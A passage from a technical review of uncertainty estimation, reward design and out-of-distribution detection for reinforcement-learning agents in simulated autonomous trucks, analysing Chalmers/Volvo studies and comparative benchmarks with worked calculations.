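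False alarms were also not measured, because the threshold was switched off during the familiar test episodes. If the agent wrongly rejected every action in one decision out of a thousand, the truck would brake hard for no reason about every 17 minutes. The estimate can also be used to find situations to add to the training, which Hoel and colleagues consider possibly more important. More false alarms are acceptable in that use, because they waste some simulator time but endanger nobody.

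The agent also received exact positions and speeds. On a real road, stopping from 25 m/s would take about 116 metres: 78 for braking, 25 for one decision interval and 13 for the brake lag. The truck could therefore stop in time if real sensors recognised the car at 150 metres, but not if they recognised it at 100 metres. If they missed the car, the agent's input would show an empty lane, and nothing in it would make the networks disagree. One-second decision intervals are also long for fast traffic, since the speeding car gains 30 metres on the truck between decisions.

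The coefficient has a mathematical flaw. Dividing by the mean cancels a change in reward scale only if engineers scale β to match. If they halve every reward but leave β at 50, the mean halves while the fixed parts stay the same size, so the ratio will probably rise. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the coefficient. If the truck earned an extra point every second, all its Q-values would rise by about 100 and the coefficient would roughly halve, even though the networks disagreed by the same amount as before.

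The coefficient is unreliable when the mean is close to zero. An action with a 91% chance of an immediate crash (−10) and a 9% chance of perfect driving (100) has an average value of about zero, so even slight disagreement makes the coefficient very large and the action is rejected, which errs on the safe side. But if a crash is even more likely, the mean and the coefficient are both negative. Taken literally, the rule would accept a coefficient of −0.5 because it is less than 0.02. If every other action failed the test, the truck would then choose the near-certain crash instead of braking. Using the absolute value of the mean removes this error, but a disagreement of two points would still produce a much larger coefficient at a mean of 5 than at a mean of 90.

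### Learned tactics, conventional control

The later truck studies from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo reduce what the agent has to learn and do not use uncertainty estimates. The agent makes only the tactical choices, and conventional controllers carry them out. Pathare's thesis collects this work, which began in 2023.

Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of this division of labour on a 2.2 km drive among 15 cars. When the agent controlled speed directly, 29.4% of runs ended in a collision or off the road. With the division of labour, this fell to 1.6%, while the average speed only dropped from 19.4 to 18.6 m/s. The agent with direct control had failed more often, in 39% of runs, before it received the distance to the vehicle ahead as a separate input, although that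 distance was already among the data on surrounding vehicles.

The improvement is large, but the starting point was poor. Hoel and colleagues' agents also controlled speed directly, and they learned to finish their test episodes without collisions. Those agents had up to five million training steps and a network designed for traffic data, whereas Pathare and colleagues used a software library's default settings and report training times for one million steps. Their result shows that the division makes learning much easier, but not how safe direct control could become with more effort. A rate of 1.6% is also far from acceptable on a road, because it amounts to one crash or road exit about every 136 km.

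For assurance, the greater benefit may be that the speed controller does not depend on training data. It is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The agent sets the desired speed v₀ and the time gap T. The formula compares the actual gap s with a desired gap s*, which grows with the truck's speed v and its closing speed Δv. The constants are the maximum acceleration a, a comfortable braking rate b and a minimum distance s₀.

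In the stopped-car example, plausible constants are 1 m/s² for a, 2 m/s² for b and 2 metres for s₀, with a time gap of two seconds. At 25 m/s, these give a desired gap of 273 metres. When the car comes into view at 200 metres, the formula gives braking of about 1.9 m/s², more than the steady 1.6 m/s² needed to stop in time. The controller needs no training on stationary cars, because the same formula applies when the speed of the car ahead is zero.

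The most recent study, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026), protects lane changes in a similar way. A rule-based filter removes a lane change from the agent's options unless there is enough room ahead in both lanes and behind in the new one. It uses the same expression for the desired gap. With the constants above and a one-second time gap, it would require more than 600 metres for a car coming from behind at 55 m/s, so it would forbid the lane change as soon as the sensors detected the car. When Pathare and colleagues removed the filter, training produced fewer collision-free ways of driving.

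Engineers can read such a filter line by line, and this one may contain a mistake. The published conditions measure distances between front bumpers and, as written, do not subtract the length of the vehicle in front. For a car behind a 16-metre truck, the true gap would be 16 metres shorter than the distance used in the rule. The software may handle this correctly, but a reviewer should check.

Two conventional rules thus cover both cases in which the standard agent crashed in 2020. They work because a stopped car and a speeding car are still vehicles in lanes, with a distance and a speed. The formula can only make the truck brake, which is not a good response to an oncoming vehicle, and it provides no response to something that the program does not represent as a vehicle in a lane. An uncertainty estimate could still be useful there if the object changes the agent's inputs. Pathare's agents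 have no such estimate, so the studies do not show how well the two protections work together. Researchers are also studying other combinations. *Reinforcement Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Truck Driving* (Hamze and Houshmand, 2026) pairs the learned agent with a controller that repeatedly optimises a plan over a limited time ahead.

### The price of a collision

Pathare and colleagues also used a cost-based reward, measured in euros instead of points, to give the agent the goals of a real haulage business. Electricity costs €0.50 per kilowatt-hour, a driver costs €50 an hour, and reaching the target earns €2.78, the cost of an ideal trip plus 20%. The penalty is €1,000 for a collision, a near collision or leaving the road.

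At these prices the agent averaged only 2.4 m/s and reached the target in 3.6% of runs. Pathare and colleagues explain that the profit from an ideal trip, only €0.46, is too small to learn from easily. After they multiplied the payment for arriving by 36, the truck reached the target in 98.8% of runs and crashed or left the road in 0.8%. Its electricity and driver cost €3.58 per trip, compared with €3.85 for the simulator's own driver model.

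The €3.58 excludes collisions, however. At the assigned cost of €1,000 each, a failure rate of 0.8% adds €8 per trip, more than twice the other costs combined. The agent saves €0.27 per trip over the simulator's driver, so it would need about 3,700 trips to cover the cost of one collision, but it had one about every 125 trips.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, offer two tests for such rewards. A reward passes the simpler one if leaving the vehicle parked scores better than a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Of the nine published driving rewards they could check, seven failed. The reward in the 2020 truck experiment also fails, because a parked truck scores 0 and a crash after 50 seconds at full speed scores 40. The cost-based reward passes easily, because a crash means a loss of about €1,001.

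The harder test is how often a vehicle may crash before parking it becomes the better choice. With the original prices, one crash cancels the profit from about 2,150 ideal trips, so driving is the better choice as long as the truck crashes less than once in 4,700 km. A truck that covers 100,000 km a year could crash 21 times in that year and still break even. Multiplying the payment for arriving by 36, the change that got the truck moving, raised the break-even crash rate about 200-fold, to one crash every 24 km. Both break-even rates ignore the penalty for near collisions, which makes the reward somewhat stricter.

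The €1,000 figure is far too low for a safety argument because it represents only the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays, which leaves out most of the harm to other people. Knox and colleagues propose adding up the costs to everyone affected, and cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for preventing one death. If one collision in a hundred killed somebody, deaths alone would add $116,000 to the average cost of a collision.

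Setting a realistic collision penalty would probably make the learning problem worse. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that drives badly and faces a heavy penalty learns not to move. They suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Pathare and colleagues tried training in stages, but their stages added electricity costs and then revenue while the collision penalty stayed the same. The stages made almost no difference, with 73.5% of runs reaching the target, compared with 73.25% without them.

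A cost-based reward would also make the coefficient of variation unreliable. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a perfect trip is negative at the start, because the costs come first and the revenue comes much later. The value crosses zero about 78 seconds before arrival. An ensemble agent with this reward and the 2020 threshold would therefore get meaningless uncertainty values partway through every normal trip.

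### Keeping the objectives separate

In the 2026 study, Pathare and colleagues move the choice of trade-off between objectives from before training to after it. The reward has three parts, for safety, driver cost and electricity cost, and the agent receives their weights as an extra input. Training still combines the parts into one number, but with many different sets of weights. An operator can then change the weights later, for instance when electricity becomes more expensive, and the truck drives differently without retraining.

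The result is a *Pareto front*, a range of driving styles where doing better on one objective means doing worse on another. In medium traffic, the slowest style that always reached the target averaged 19.4 m/s and cost €1.78 in electricity and €2.15 in wages over 3 km. The fastest averaged 22.1 m/s and cost €2.16 in electricity and €1.85 in wages. A haulier can see from these separate figures what extra speed costs, which a single total would hide.

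The front is much less informative about safety. Pathare and colleagues tried 500 sets of weights, ran each for five episodes, and kept only the driving styles that had no collisions, since a trip that ends early in a crash appears to cost little. Five episodes without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 45% per trip (at 95% confidence). A style that crashes on one trip in ten would still pass 59% of the time. Some of the remaining styles are plainly unsuitable for a motorway. In each traffic setting, the front includes trucks that drive at 1 to 2 m/s and never arrive, because they use very little electricity.

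The label "safety" on the first part of the reward is also misleading, because that part includes the €4.41 paid for completing the trip as well as the €1,000 charge for a collision. If an operator puts all the weight on safety, wages and electricity no longer count, and driving scores better than parking as long as the truck crashes less than once in 227 trips. With equal weights, the limit is about one crash in 1,370 trips. In this comparison, the maximum safety setting therefore favours driving at higher crash rates than equal weights do. Knox and colleagues point out that their tests also apply to weights chosen after training. A manufacturer would have to test every setting that an operator can select, or lock the settings it has not tested.

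## Simulated blind intersections: separating chance from ignorance

The motorway agent used disagreement between its networks to measure only the uncertainty that comes from limited training. At a junction where a building hides the crossing road, well-trained networks can agree on the probability of a crash even though the risk remains. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) therefore added an estimate of the uncertainty due to chance to their ensemble method and tested it on a simulated truck.

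### The junction

The truck is 12 metres long, starts 200 metres before the junction and has to give way to cars from both sides. Once a second, the agent chooses between "stop", "cruise" (keep the current speed) and "go". A car-following formula turns the choice into an acceleration between −3 and 1 m/s². The agent earns 10 points for crossing and loses 10 for a collision or for getting too close to another vehicle. Waiting is not penalised directly, but the discount factor of 0.95 halves the reward for crossing with every 13.5 seconds of delay.

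The outcome depends partly on chance. A hidden car may appear, a visible one may turn off or go straight on, and drivers prefer different speeds between 10 and 15 m/s. In the dense-traffic version, a car arrives every two seconds on average. A truck that starts from rest at 1 m/s² needs more than six seconds to move 20 metres. If cars arrive at random, only about one gap in 25 lasts that long, so a cautious truck will wait a long time.

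### Learning the whole distribution

A Q-value is an average, so it can be high for an action that usually gives a quick crossing but has a small chance of causing a crash. A *quantile function* describes the full range of outcomes. For any τ between 0 and 1, the truck has probability τ of getting a return of Z_τ(s,a) or less. If Z₀.₁ is −8 for driving on, one attempt in ten ends with a return of −8 or worse. Each network takes τ as an extra input and outputs the corresponding return for every action.

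The networks learn these values through a lopsided penalty for errors. After each second of driving, the training program calculates

$$\delta = r + \gamma Z_{\tau'}(s',a') - Z_\tau(s,a)$$

where τ′ is another randomly drawn level and a′ is the best action in the next state s′. If δ is positive, the estimate was too low, and the program multiplies the penalty by τ. If δ is negative, it multiplies the penalty by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.1, an overestimate therefore costs nine times as much as an equally large underestimate. This pushes the estimate down until about a tenth of the outcomes lie below it.

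The agent has ten such networks, each with a fixed random part like those in the motorway agent. It samples every network at 32 evenly spaced levels of τ and accepts an action only if

$$\mathrm{Var}_\tau\big[\mathrm{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big] < \sigma_a^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mathrm{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big] < \sigma_e^2$$

The left-hand condition limits aleatoric uncertainty, measured as the spread across the levels of τ after averaging the ten networks at each level. The right-hand condition limits epistemic uncertainty, measured as the spread across the networks after averaging each network's levels into a single Q-value.

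An invented example with three networks and four levels shows how the two variances separate the cases:

| Situation | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Variance across levels | Variance across networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar junction, hidden road | −9, 5, 7, 7 | −8, 6, 7, 7 | −7, 7, 7, 7 | 40.5 | 0.2 |
| Visible car, faster than any in training | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

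At the hidden road, all the networks predict a bad outcome at the lowest level, so the variance is large across levels and small across networks. With the fast car, each network predicts a narrow range, but the ranges differ. If σ_a is 1.5 and σ_e is 1.0, the agent rejects the first action because its variance across levels exceeds 2.25, and the second because its variance across networks exceeds 1.0.

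In the experiments, the agent checks only the action with the highest mean. If that action fails either test, the backup policy takes over and stops the truck if there is still room before the junction.

Variance is an imperfect measure of danger because it also includes harmless differences between outcomes. If an action leads to a crossing after either 3 or 20 seconds, with equal probability, the returns are about 8.6 and 3.6. Their standard deviation is 2.5, so the action fails a threshold of 2.0 even though neither outcome is dangerous. A collision that is certain to happen has no variance, so the thresholds will not reject it, though its low mean return normally rules it out.

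Sampling at 32 levels can also miss rare crashes. Suppose an action ends the episode at once, with a 99% chance of crossing (+10) and a 1% chance of a collision (−10). The true standard deviation is 2.0. The lowest sampled level is 1/32, or about 3%, so with an exact quantile function all 32 samples would be +10 and the variance would be zero. Hoel and colleagues use a smoothed training penalty, which lets some of the rare loss show in the samples. Even so, a network that minimised this penalty perfectly would give a standard deviation of only 0.6, and the action would pass the strictest threshold in the experiments, 1.0.

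Developers can check learned distributions directly in a simulator by restarting it from the same moment many times and counting the outcomes. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) did this for agents that play simple video games. The restarts refuted 40–95% of the largest differences in risk that the agents' distributions implied between two actions, and using an ensemble did not solve the problem. In a game that Prasad built around real gambles of known size, however, the restarts confirmed 97% of such differences. The junction also contains real gambles, so its quantile estimates may be better than those from the ordinary games, but only the same kind of check would establish that.

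### Training for the worst outcomes

An agent can also allow for chance by aiming for something other than the highest average. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Z_\tau\,d\tau$$

With α = 1, this is the ordinary mean. For the hidden road in the table, the networks' average values are −8, 6, 7 and 7. Their mean is 3, but the worst half averages −1. If stopping gives a guaranteed return of 2, an ordinary agent drives on and an agent with α = 0.5 stops. To train the cautious agent, the program draws τ only from the range 0 to α when it chooses actions.

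Hoel and colleagues tried this in sparse traffic with a single quantile network. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduced collisions but increased the mean crossing time by around 50%. In one episode, the truck approached at 15 m/s while a car was hidden to the west. Both agents' quantile functions showed a below 10% chance of a negative return. The ordinary agent (α = 1) drove on and crashed, while the cautious agent (α = 0.5) did not crash.

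Training one ordinary agent and lowering α afterwards can fail, as Hoel shows with a game of two decisions. The player first chooses between taking 1 point and continuing, or stopping with 0. A player who continues can then accept a gamble that gives +4 or −2 points with equal probability, or decline it for 0.

With α = 0.5, the best plan is to take the point and decline the gamble, for a certain total of 1. But an agent trained for the highest average has learned to accept the gamble, which is worth 1 point on average, so its quantile function for continuing contains totals of 5 and −1. If engineers then set α to 0.5, the agent values continuing at −1 and stops with 0. It gives up the free point because of a gamble it would decline anyway at the new setting. The same error occurs for any α below 0.6. At a junction, the free point might correspond to creeping forward to where the truck can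 see along the road and still stop.

The failure does not always occur. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* discusses an earlier study in which lowering α after training reduced collisions at a junction. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019), an agent in the CARLA simulator was switched after training to choosing actions by a low quantile, and it improved on almost every safety measure. It hit other cars more often, but with about half the impact. Theory supports training for the intended level of caution. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give a case in which no single policy that takes the risk level as an input is optimal at every level, and recommend a separate policy for each.

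Even training with the right α does not guarantee the best CVaR for a whole trip. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that policies based only on the current state are not enough for this. How much risk to accept can also depend on the points already won or lost, which the truck agent's state does not include.

### Collisions and waiting times

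The dense-traffic experiment compares several agents on the same 1,000 test episodes. Each figure is an average over five training runs. The crossing time is the mean length of an episode, and an episode ends after 100 seconds if the truck has not crossed.

| Agent | Setting | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Single quantile network | α = 1 | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
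| Single quantile network | α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Single quantile network | α = 1, σ_a = 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| Ten quantile networks | No thresholds | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ten quantile networks | σ_a = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ten quantile networks | σ_a = 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ten quantile networks | σ_a = 1.5, σ_e = 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

For the single network, a threshold on uncertainty due to chance gave the same collision rate as training with α = 0.1, and the truck crossed almost six seconds sooner. Engineers can also adjust the threshold after training. Unlike training with a low α, however, a threshold requires a backup policy that is safer than the rejected action.

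One episode shows what the threshold on chance does. A car approached slowly from the west, behind another car that had just turned off. The agent gave "go" the highest mean because a car moving that slowly usually turns off too, but this one went straight on. The variance for "go" was 12.0, so any threshold below that would have stopped the truck in time.

In the last three rows, a moderate threshold on chance left 0.3% of episodes ending in a collision. Tightening that threshold eliminated the collisions but added 24 seconds to the average crossing. Adding a threshold on ignorance instead also eliminated them and added only 1.7 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations were so rare in training that the networks still disagreed about them. If so, the threshold on ignorance is useful in ordinary traffic as well as in conditions absent from training.

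The gain requires more computation. The agent needs 320 network evaluations per decision, 32 for each of the ten networks, and training took 96 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 12 for the standard agent. But the networks are small, and the evaluations can run in parallel.

### No collisions in a thousand crossings

A test without collisions does not show that the collision rate is zero. Suppose each crossing has the same probability *p* of a collision, independently of the others. The probability of *n* crossings without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

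$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 crossings, the bound is about 0.3%, or one collision in roughly 330 crossings. At that rate, a truck that crossed 50 such junctions a day would crash about once a week. The bound is only three times lower than the 0.9% measured without thresholds.

Five agents completed the test without a collision, but all five faced the same 1,000 episodes and a manufacturer would install only one of them, so the results are not equivalent to 5,000 independent crossings by one agent. The bound also assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the thresholds. Hoel and colleagues tried several settings on the same episodes, so the successful ones may have succeeded partly by luck. A fair test would fix the agent and its thresholds before generating new episodes.

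To show a collision rate below one in a million crossings, an agent would need to complete about three million crossings without a collision. At 48.9 seconds each, that is nearly 41,000 hours of driving, which is practical in simulation when split across many computers but would take one real truck almost five years without a break. A single collision would raise the number of crossings needed to about 4.7 million. The result would apply only to traffic like that in the simulator.

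### Faster cross traffic

Hoel and colleagues then raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 m/s, the maximum in training, to as much as 25 m/s (90 km/h). To keep chance out of the result, they started the truck at 7 m/s, close to the junction and with a clear view. Without a threshold on ignorance, collisions became more frequent as the cars got faster. A strict enough threshold prevented the increase, but more episodes then timed out because the truck had not crossed after 100 seconds.

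In one example, a truck controlled by an ensemble without quantile functions encountered a car approaching at 23 m/s. The variance across networks for "go" was 57.8, above the threshold of 16. The truck stopped with the threshold in place, but without it drove on and was in a collision three seconds later.

A timeout has no consequences in the simulator, but on a road the truck would hold up everyone behind it. If local drivers regularly exceeded the speeds in its training, the truck might repeatedly get stuck at junctions, and the operator would be tempted to relax the threshold. More training with fast cars would be better. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) similarly describes policies trained to reduce risk as often too conservative when uncertainty is high. It proposes accounting for uncertainty in a separate safety check instead.

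The number of networks and the size β of their fixed random parts had little effect on driving in familiar traffic, where even β = 0 gave reasonable results. But in the fast-traffic test, if either number was too small, the networks' outputs differed too little in response to the fast cars, and the truck crashed more often. An engineer who chose these settings by looking only at familiar traffic could end up with a controller that drives well there but whose warning system does not work.

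*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) had found a similar pattern with an ensemble that measured only ignorance. The threshold prevented all collisions in 100 familiar test episodes and most collisions in episodes with faster traffic. By the formula above, 100 episodes without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 3%. The emergency action could also brake at up to 10 m/s², more than three times the truck's limit in the later study, so a heavy vehicle might not achieve the same result.

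### After the truck can no longer stop

The backup policy returns control to the agent once the truck can no longer stop before the junction, which at 15 m/s happens 37.5 metres away. If the crossing road is 10 metres wide, the truck then needs about four seconds to fully clear the junction. During that time, the uncertainty estimates do not affect what the truck does, however high they rise.

A car at 25 m/s covers 100 metres in four seconds. If a building hides the car until it is closer than that, a warning based on ignorance comes too late. The threshold on chance can reject "go" earlier, while the road still looks empty, but only for the kinds of hidden car that the agent learned about in training. The fast-traffic test does not raise this problem, because nothing blocks the truck's view and, at 7 m/s, the truck needs only about 8 metres to stop. A more demanding test would combine fast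 cars with a hidden road and count how often the backup policy returned a rejected decision to the agent.

Hoel and colleagues made the simulated crossing cars ignore the truck, because drivers who braked for it would have prevented many collisions and hidden the differences between the agents. As a result, the collision rates do not predict those on a real road. Real drivers often brake for a truck that pulls out, which would lower the rate. They may also wave it through or change their minds, and the agent did not encounter either in training. Restoring normal braking during training could teach the agent to pull out and rely on others to stop.

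### Choosing what to train next

Uncertainty estimates can also show which situations an agent should practise. Volvo's *Managing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* describes the procedure. Engineers train the agent, calculate both variances for a list of state–action pairs, and then build a second simulator in which the selected states occur more often. The earlier lane-change example is state S1 in the application's table of fifteen invented pairs. Values above the limits of 4.0 for chance and 1.0 for ignorance are in bold:

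| State | Variance from chance, by action | Variance from ignorance, by action |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.1, 1.5, **44** | 0.3, 0.2, **2.2** |
| S2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.1 |
| S3 | **10.1**, 1.7, 2.6, 3.4, 1.5, **12.5**, 3.3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 |
| S4 | 1.7, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2 |

Which states are selected depends heavily on the rule. If one action above the limit for ignorance is enough, only S1 qualifies. If an action can exceed either limit, S3 qualifies too. Volvo's application also allows engineers to average the ignorance values over all the actions in a state. S1 then scores (0.3 + 0.2 + 2.2)/3 = 0.9, just under the limit, and no state qualifies. Another option is to add the two variances for each action, average the sums and compare the result with 5.0. S1 then scores 16.4 and S3 scores 5.4, so both qualify.

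Selecting S1 because of a single uncertain action seems the most sensible rule. Averaging lets two well-understood actions hide one that the agent knows little about, and the agent may prefer that action. The case for S3 is weaker because its high values come from chance, which more practice cannot remove. Practice might still teach the agent to choose one of the five less risky actions, though.

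The list of pairs can come from real traffic. In a related application, *Uncertainty-Directed Training of a Reinforcement Learning Agent for Tactical Decision-Making* (2023), the vehicle's sensors record the situations it meets, and engineers evaluate only those. This directs training towards conditions that occur on the road, but the recordings may miss rare hazards. The application also allows a moving threshold that always selects a fixed percentage of pairs. It helps engineers plan the next round of training, but they cannot use it to tell when the agent has had enough training, because some pairs will exceed it however good the agent becomes.

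Neither application reports results from an agent retrained in this way. Retraining also changes the network's behaviour in situations that nobody selected, so engineers would have to repeat the earlier tests and check the thresholds again. The procedure cannot find situations in which all ten networks agree on a wrong value, because the variance across networks is then close to zero.

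## Comparative tests: how reliable uncertainty estimates are

Each truck experiment tested its uncertainty estimates on only a few kinds of unfamiliar traffic. Comparative tests run several methods under many kinds of change and count how often each method detects a problem and how often it raises a false alarm. Most of these tests use games, images or cars, so their results apply only indirectly to heavy vehicles.

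### Eight detectors and nine faults

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight methods of *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognising conditions unlike those in training. Their agent lands a simulated spacecraft in the game LunarLander and learns Q-values, as the truck agents do. They fitted every detector to 30 normal runs, then tested the detectors on 20 new runs for each of nine faults, introducing the fault a third of the way through each run. Some faults corrupted the agent's readings with noise, gaps or delays. Others changed the craft's behaviour, for instance by making an engine stick or magnifying every movement, as a change in mass or friction might.

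Each detector scores every step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The *AUROC*, which compares detectors without fixing a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table also gives the share of normal steps that cause an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured with a different threshold, set in advance on normal runs, and a run without any alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

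| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over recent steps | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Density estimate | Rarity of the state among normal states | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several networks' predictions | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |
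| Autoencoder | Error in compressing and rebuilding the input | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |

The other three detectors had lower AUROCs and false-alarm rates of 74% to 81%. The dynamics model separated faulty from normal steps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal runs. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still warn too late.

The averages hide large differences between faults. The best detector for noisy readings had an AUROC of 0.999, but for delayed readings the best reached only 0.697, with false alarms on 85% of normal steps. A delayed reading is hard to recognise because it was a normal reading a moment earlier. On a truck, a timestamp would catch this fault without a learned detector. The hardest fault to detect changed the craft's movement only when its main engine fired, and the best AUROC for it was 0.636. Similarly,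 faded brakes on a truck show only when the truck brakes.

These results come from one agent in one game. Its ensemble predicted the next state, whereas the truck agents' uncertainty estimates come from differences between their networks' Q-values, so the 64.2% does not estimate how the truck agents would perform.

### A driving test

Ensembles did much better in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), which tested them on a simulated car that steers from camera images. The car had learned by imitating a human driver, not by reinforcement learning. The test included 265 failures, in which the car left the track because of darkness, bad weather or defects that researchers had put into the network. To be useful, a warning had to come one to three seconds before the failure.

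The tests compared ensembles, *dropout*, an autoencoder and a method based on the image regions that most influence the network. Dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. In the table, recall is the share of failures with a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that were correct.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
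| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% |
| Dropout, 32 runs per image | 37% | 92% |
| Autoencoder | 60% | 79% |
| Influential image regions | 24% | 88% |

The precision figures would be lower on a road, where failures are far rarer than in a test built around them. Grewal and colleagues also report each method's results at the threshold that worked best on these same failures, which favours all the methods. Subtle changes were harder to detect. Three seconds before a failure, the 50-network ensemble gave a warning in every extreme-weather case but in only 70% of moderate-weather cases. Three seconds was enough for a car at 30 mph, but a truck braking at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s needs more than six seconds to stop.

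Ensembles ranked first in this test and fourth in LunarLander. The tasks and faults differ too much to tell which result is closer to what would happen on a truck, so a manufacturer cannot cite either result in place of testing its own agent.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

An ensemble gives a warning only if its networks produce different answers where they lack data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that process linked objects, such as the sensors along a road system. Networks trained separately made very similar predictions, and they still agreed when conditions changed and their errors grew. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that disagreement also shrinks as networks get wider. The truck agents use small networks with fixed random parts that make their outputs differ, which should help. A manufacturer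 that moved to larger networks would have to retest the warning.

More training data may not solve this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that ensembles get worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs as the amount of familiar data grows. This is partly reasonable, because no alarm is needed if all the networks handle a new type of trailer correctly. The dangerous case is when they all give a high value to holding speed towards a stopped car. Developers can find such errors only by comparing confident decisions with what happens next.

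### Thresholds that stop working

An estimate is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the moments it gives a 10% chance of failure should end in failure. Engineers can correct a poorly calibrated estimate by rescaling it on recorded data, but the correction may stop working when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on networks that locate objects around a car. When the sensor data was corrupted, the standard corrections left calibration about the same as with no correction. Corrections that also accounted for how unusual the input was did better. In tests on photographs, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that a severe change in conditions could make a corrected network worse calibrated than an uncorrected one.

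Risk estimates can also be calibrated without being informative. When Prasad rescaled the risk estimates of game-playing agents, false claims about risk became less common, but only because the rescaling shrank every large estimate. The rescaled estimates showed none of the real differences in risk.

Alarm thresholds have the same weakness. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors with thresholds set on training data produced 1.94 times the intended rate of false alarms on new data that was supposed to be familiar, because the new data varied slightly more than the training data.

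*Conformal prediction* produces a margin of error with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose engineers want to predict where a vehicle will be in six seconds. They make the prediction for 1,000 recorded vehicles and measure the errors. The 901st smallest error becomes the margin. If the next vehicle comes from the same population as the recorded ones, it has at least a 90% chance of ending up within that distance of its predicted position. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are crude, but the margin will be larger.

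*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applied this method to almost 50,000 vehicle movements from nuScenes, a public set of recordings made in Boston and Singapore. The predictions assumed constant speed and direction. The resulting 24-metre margin covered 90.1% of new cases. Moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed the errors, but a margin based on vehicles driving straight covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles.

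Wider margins of 30 to 37 metres brought the coverage of turning vehicles back above 90%, but to calculate them engineers have to decide in advance how large a change to allow for. Even the original 24 metres spans several lanes, so a truck that kept out of every such margin could hardly move in traffic. A better prediction model would make the margins smaller.

Heavy vehicles also need a margin for uncertainty in their own position. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) points out that uncertainty about heading can greatly enlarge the area a trailer might occupy, even on a nearly straight path. A three-degree heading error moves the rear of a 13.6-metre trailer sideways by about 70 centimetres.

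### Vehicles missing from the list

If the sensors miss a stopped car, the truck agent's networks receive input showing an empty lane. This is one of the most familiar situations in training, so nothing in the input would make their outputs disagree. Conformal prediction does not help either, because its guarantee covers only the objects and times included in the calculation (*Predictive Semantic Safety*, 2026).

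A separate monitor can look inside the perception system for signs that it has missed an object. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built one for a network that finds objects with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They tested it on 6,019 moments from nuScenes. In 15% of these, the network had missed at least one road user, or misplaced it by more than three metres, in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car.

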